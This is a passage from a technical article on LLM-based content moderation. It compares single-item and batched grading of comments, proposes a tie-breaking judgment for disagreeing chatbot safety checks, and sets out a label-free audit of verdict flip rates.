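When the checks disagree, the platform could ask the model which earlier messages matter, then have it judge the latest request again with only those messages. For the user who threatened a flatmate, the threat would be kept, so the request should still look unsafe. If the model can't find a relevant message, the platform has little reason to let the rest of the conversation change the verdict. The new judgment matters more than the model's explanation, because the model may not identify the real cause of its own verdict.

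Refusing whenever either check flags a request would be simpler, but it would refuse more harmless requests. If one check wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the other 3%, the combination would wrongly flag between 3 and 5%. The third judgment is needed only when the checks disagree, so it could avoid some of these refusals with modest extra computation. This arrangement is a proposal, and a platform should test it before relying on it.

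Each check should also start from a fresh prompt. If the prompt includes the filter's earlier labels, they may affect the next one, as they do in a batch. The platform can give the filter the user's messages and the chatbot's answers, which show what help the user has already received, but leave out the filter's labels. It could also replace earlier refusals with a neutral note, because the refused request already contains the evidence about the user.

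### Is single-item grading just another context?

A prompt with one comment is arguably just one possible context, and there is no special reason to treat its verdict as the correct one. Xie and Alanwar's results support this. After they adjusted the threshold, single-item verdicts disagreed with the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of decisions, while verdicts from one batch disagreed with the majority of thirteen others on 11.0%. For one combination of model and task, when the single-item verdict differed from the majority of fifteen batches, the human label matched the majority 83% of the time.

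The main argument for single-item grading is therefore equal treatment rather than accuracy. Single-item grading also lets a reviewer rerun the prompt and get the same verdict, apart from numerical noise.

Consistency can be harmful when the model is wrong. If it mistakes a dialect for abuse, single-item grading may remove the same people's comments every time, while batched grading would sometimes keep them by chance. Creel and Hellman's argument suggests that this repeated exclusion is worse than a single arbitrary decision. But a platform can more easily find and correct an error that occurs every time. Batching also doesn't reliably protect people from repeated errors, since many comments get the same wrong verdict in nearly every batch.

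The wording of the instructions also affects single-item verdicts. Rewording the instructions changed 3 to 5% of the harm decisions made by the five main models in Xie and Alanwar's study. A platform could average the results of three wordings for each comment. In the earlier example this would use 450 tokens, slightly fewer than nine reorderings of a cached batch would use, and the verdict would still be independent of other people's comments.

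Another objection is that some larger models seem to rank comments better in batches. Qwen3-32B's AUROC on harm rose from 0.760 when it judged comments alone to 0.815 in batches, but much of this gain came from ties. The four larger models gave 36 to 52% of comments a rating of 3 when judging them alone, so AUROC couldn't measure how they would rank those comments against each other. Xie and Alanwar removed the ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a comment with a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2 would score 2.6. With these scores, Qwen3-32B's AUROC was only 0.012 higher in batches.

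Frohmann and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from comparing passages when models judged their relevance. A model trained to score one passage at a time had a ranking quality of 0.466, compared with 0.459 for a model that scored 20 together. But seeing several documents helped when a question needed information from more than one of them. In that case the neighbours contain relevant evidence, which is rare in a random batch of comments.

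### An audit without labels

A moderation team can use flip rates to audit its own system without any human labels. For batches of 25, the audit could work like this:

1. Choose 2,000 recent comments and decide how many extra flips would be acceptable.
2. Rate the comments in random batches with the usual prompt.
3. Rate the same batches again without changing anything.
4. Rate the same batches with new item labels, then with the original labels and reworded instructions.
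5. Shuffle the comments into new random batches and rate them again with the usual prompt.
6. Rate each comment alone.

The batched runs take 400 requests and the last step takes 2,000. The team should compare each run with the run in step 2, counting the decisions that changed and the total number of flags.

| Result | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| New batches change about as many decisions as steps 3 and 4 | Keep batching if the single-item decisions also match closely |
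| New batches change clearly more decisions | Judge comments alone or use a mask |
| Batches flag a different number of comments from single-item grading | Adjust the threshold, then compare individual decisions again |
| The totals match, but many individual decisions differ from single-item grading | Judge comments alone or use a mask |

With 2,000 comments, a measured flip rate of 13% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points in either direction. The true margin is slightly larger because comments in the same batch affect each other. If the rate is close to the team's limit, the team can repeat the shuffle a few times.

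Most random batches contain an ordinary mix of comments, so they don't test the worst case. To test it, the team could take 100 comments close to the threshold and rate each one among mild neighbours, then among severe ones. If the team uses a mask, it should also try the checks from *Bongard* and reorder, rename, delete and add neighbours. These changes should not affect the target's rating beyond numerical noise.

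For a chatbot, the team can place an unrelated conversation before a request and see whether the safety check's verdict changes. The team should repeat the audit whenever it changes the prompt or batch size, or the provider updates the model.
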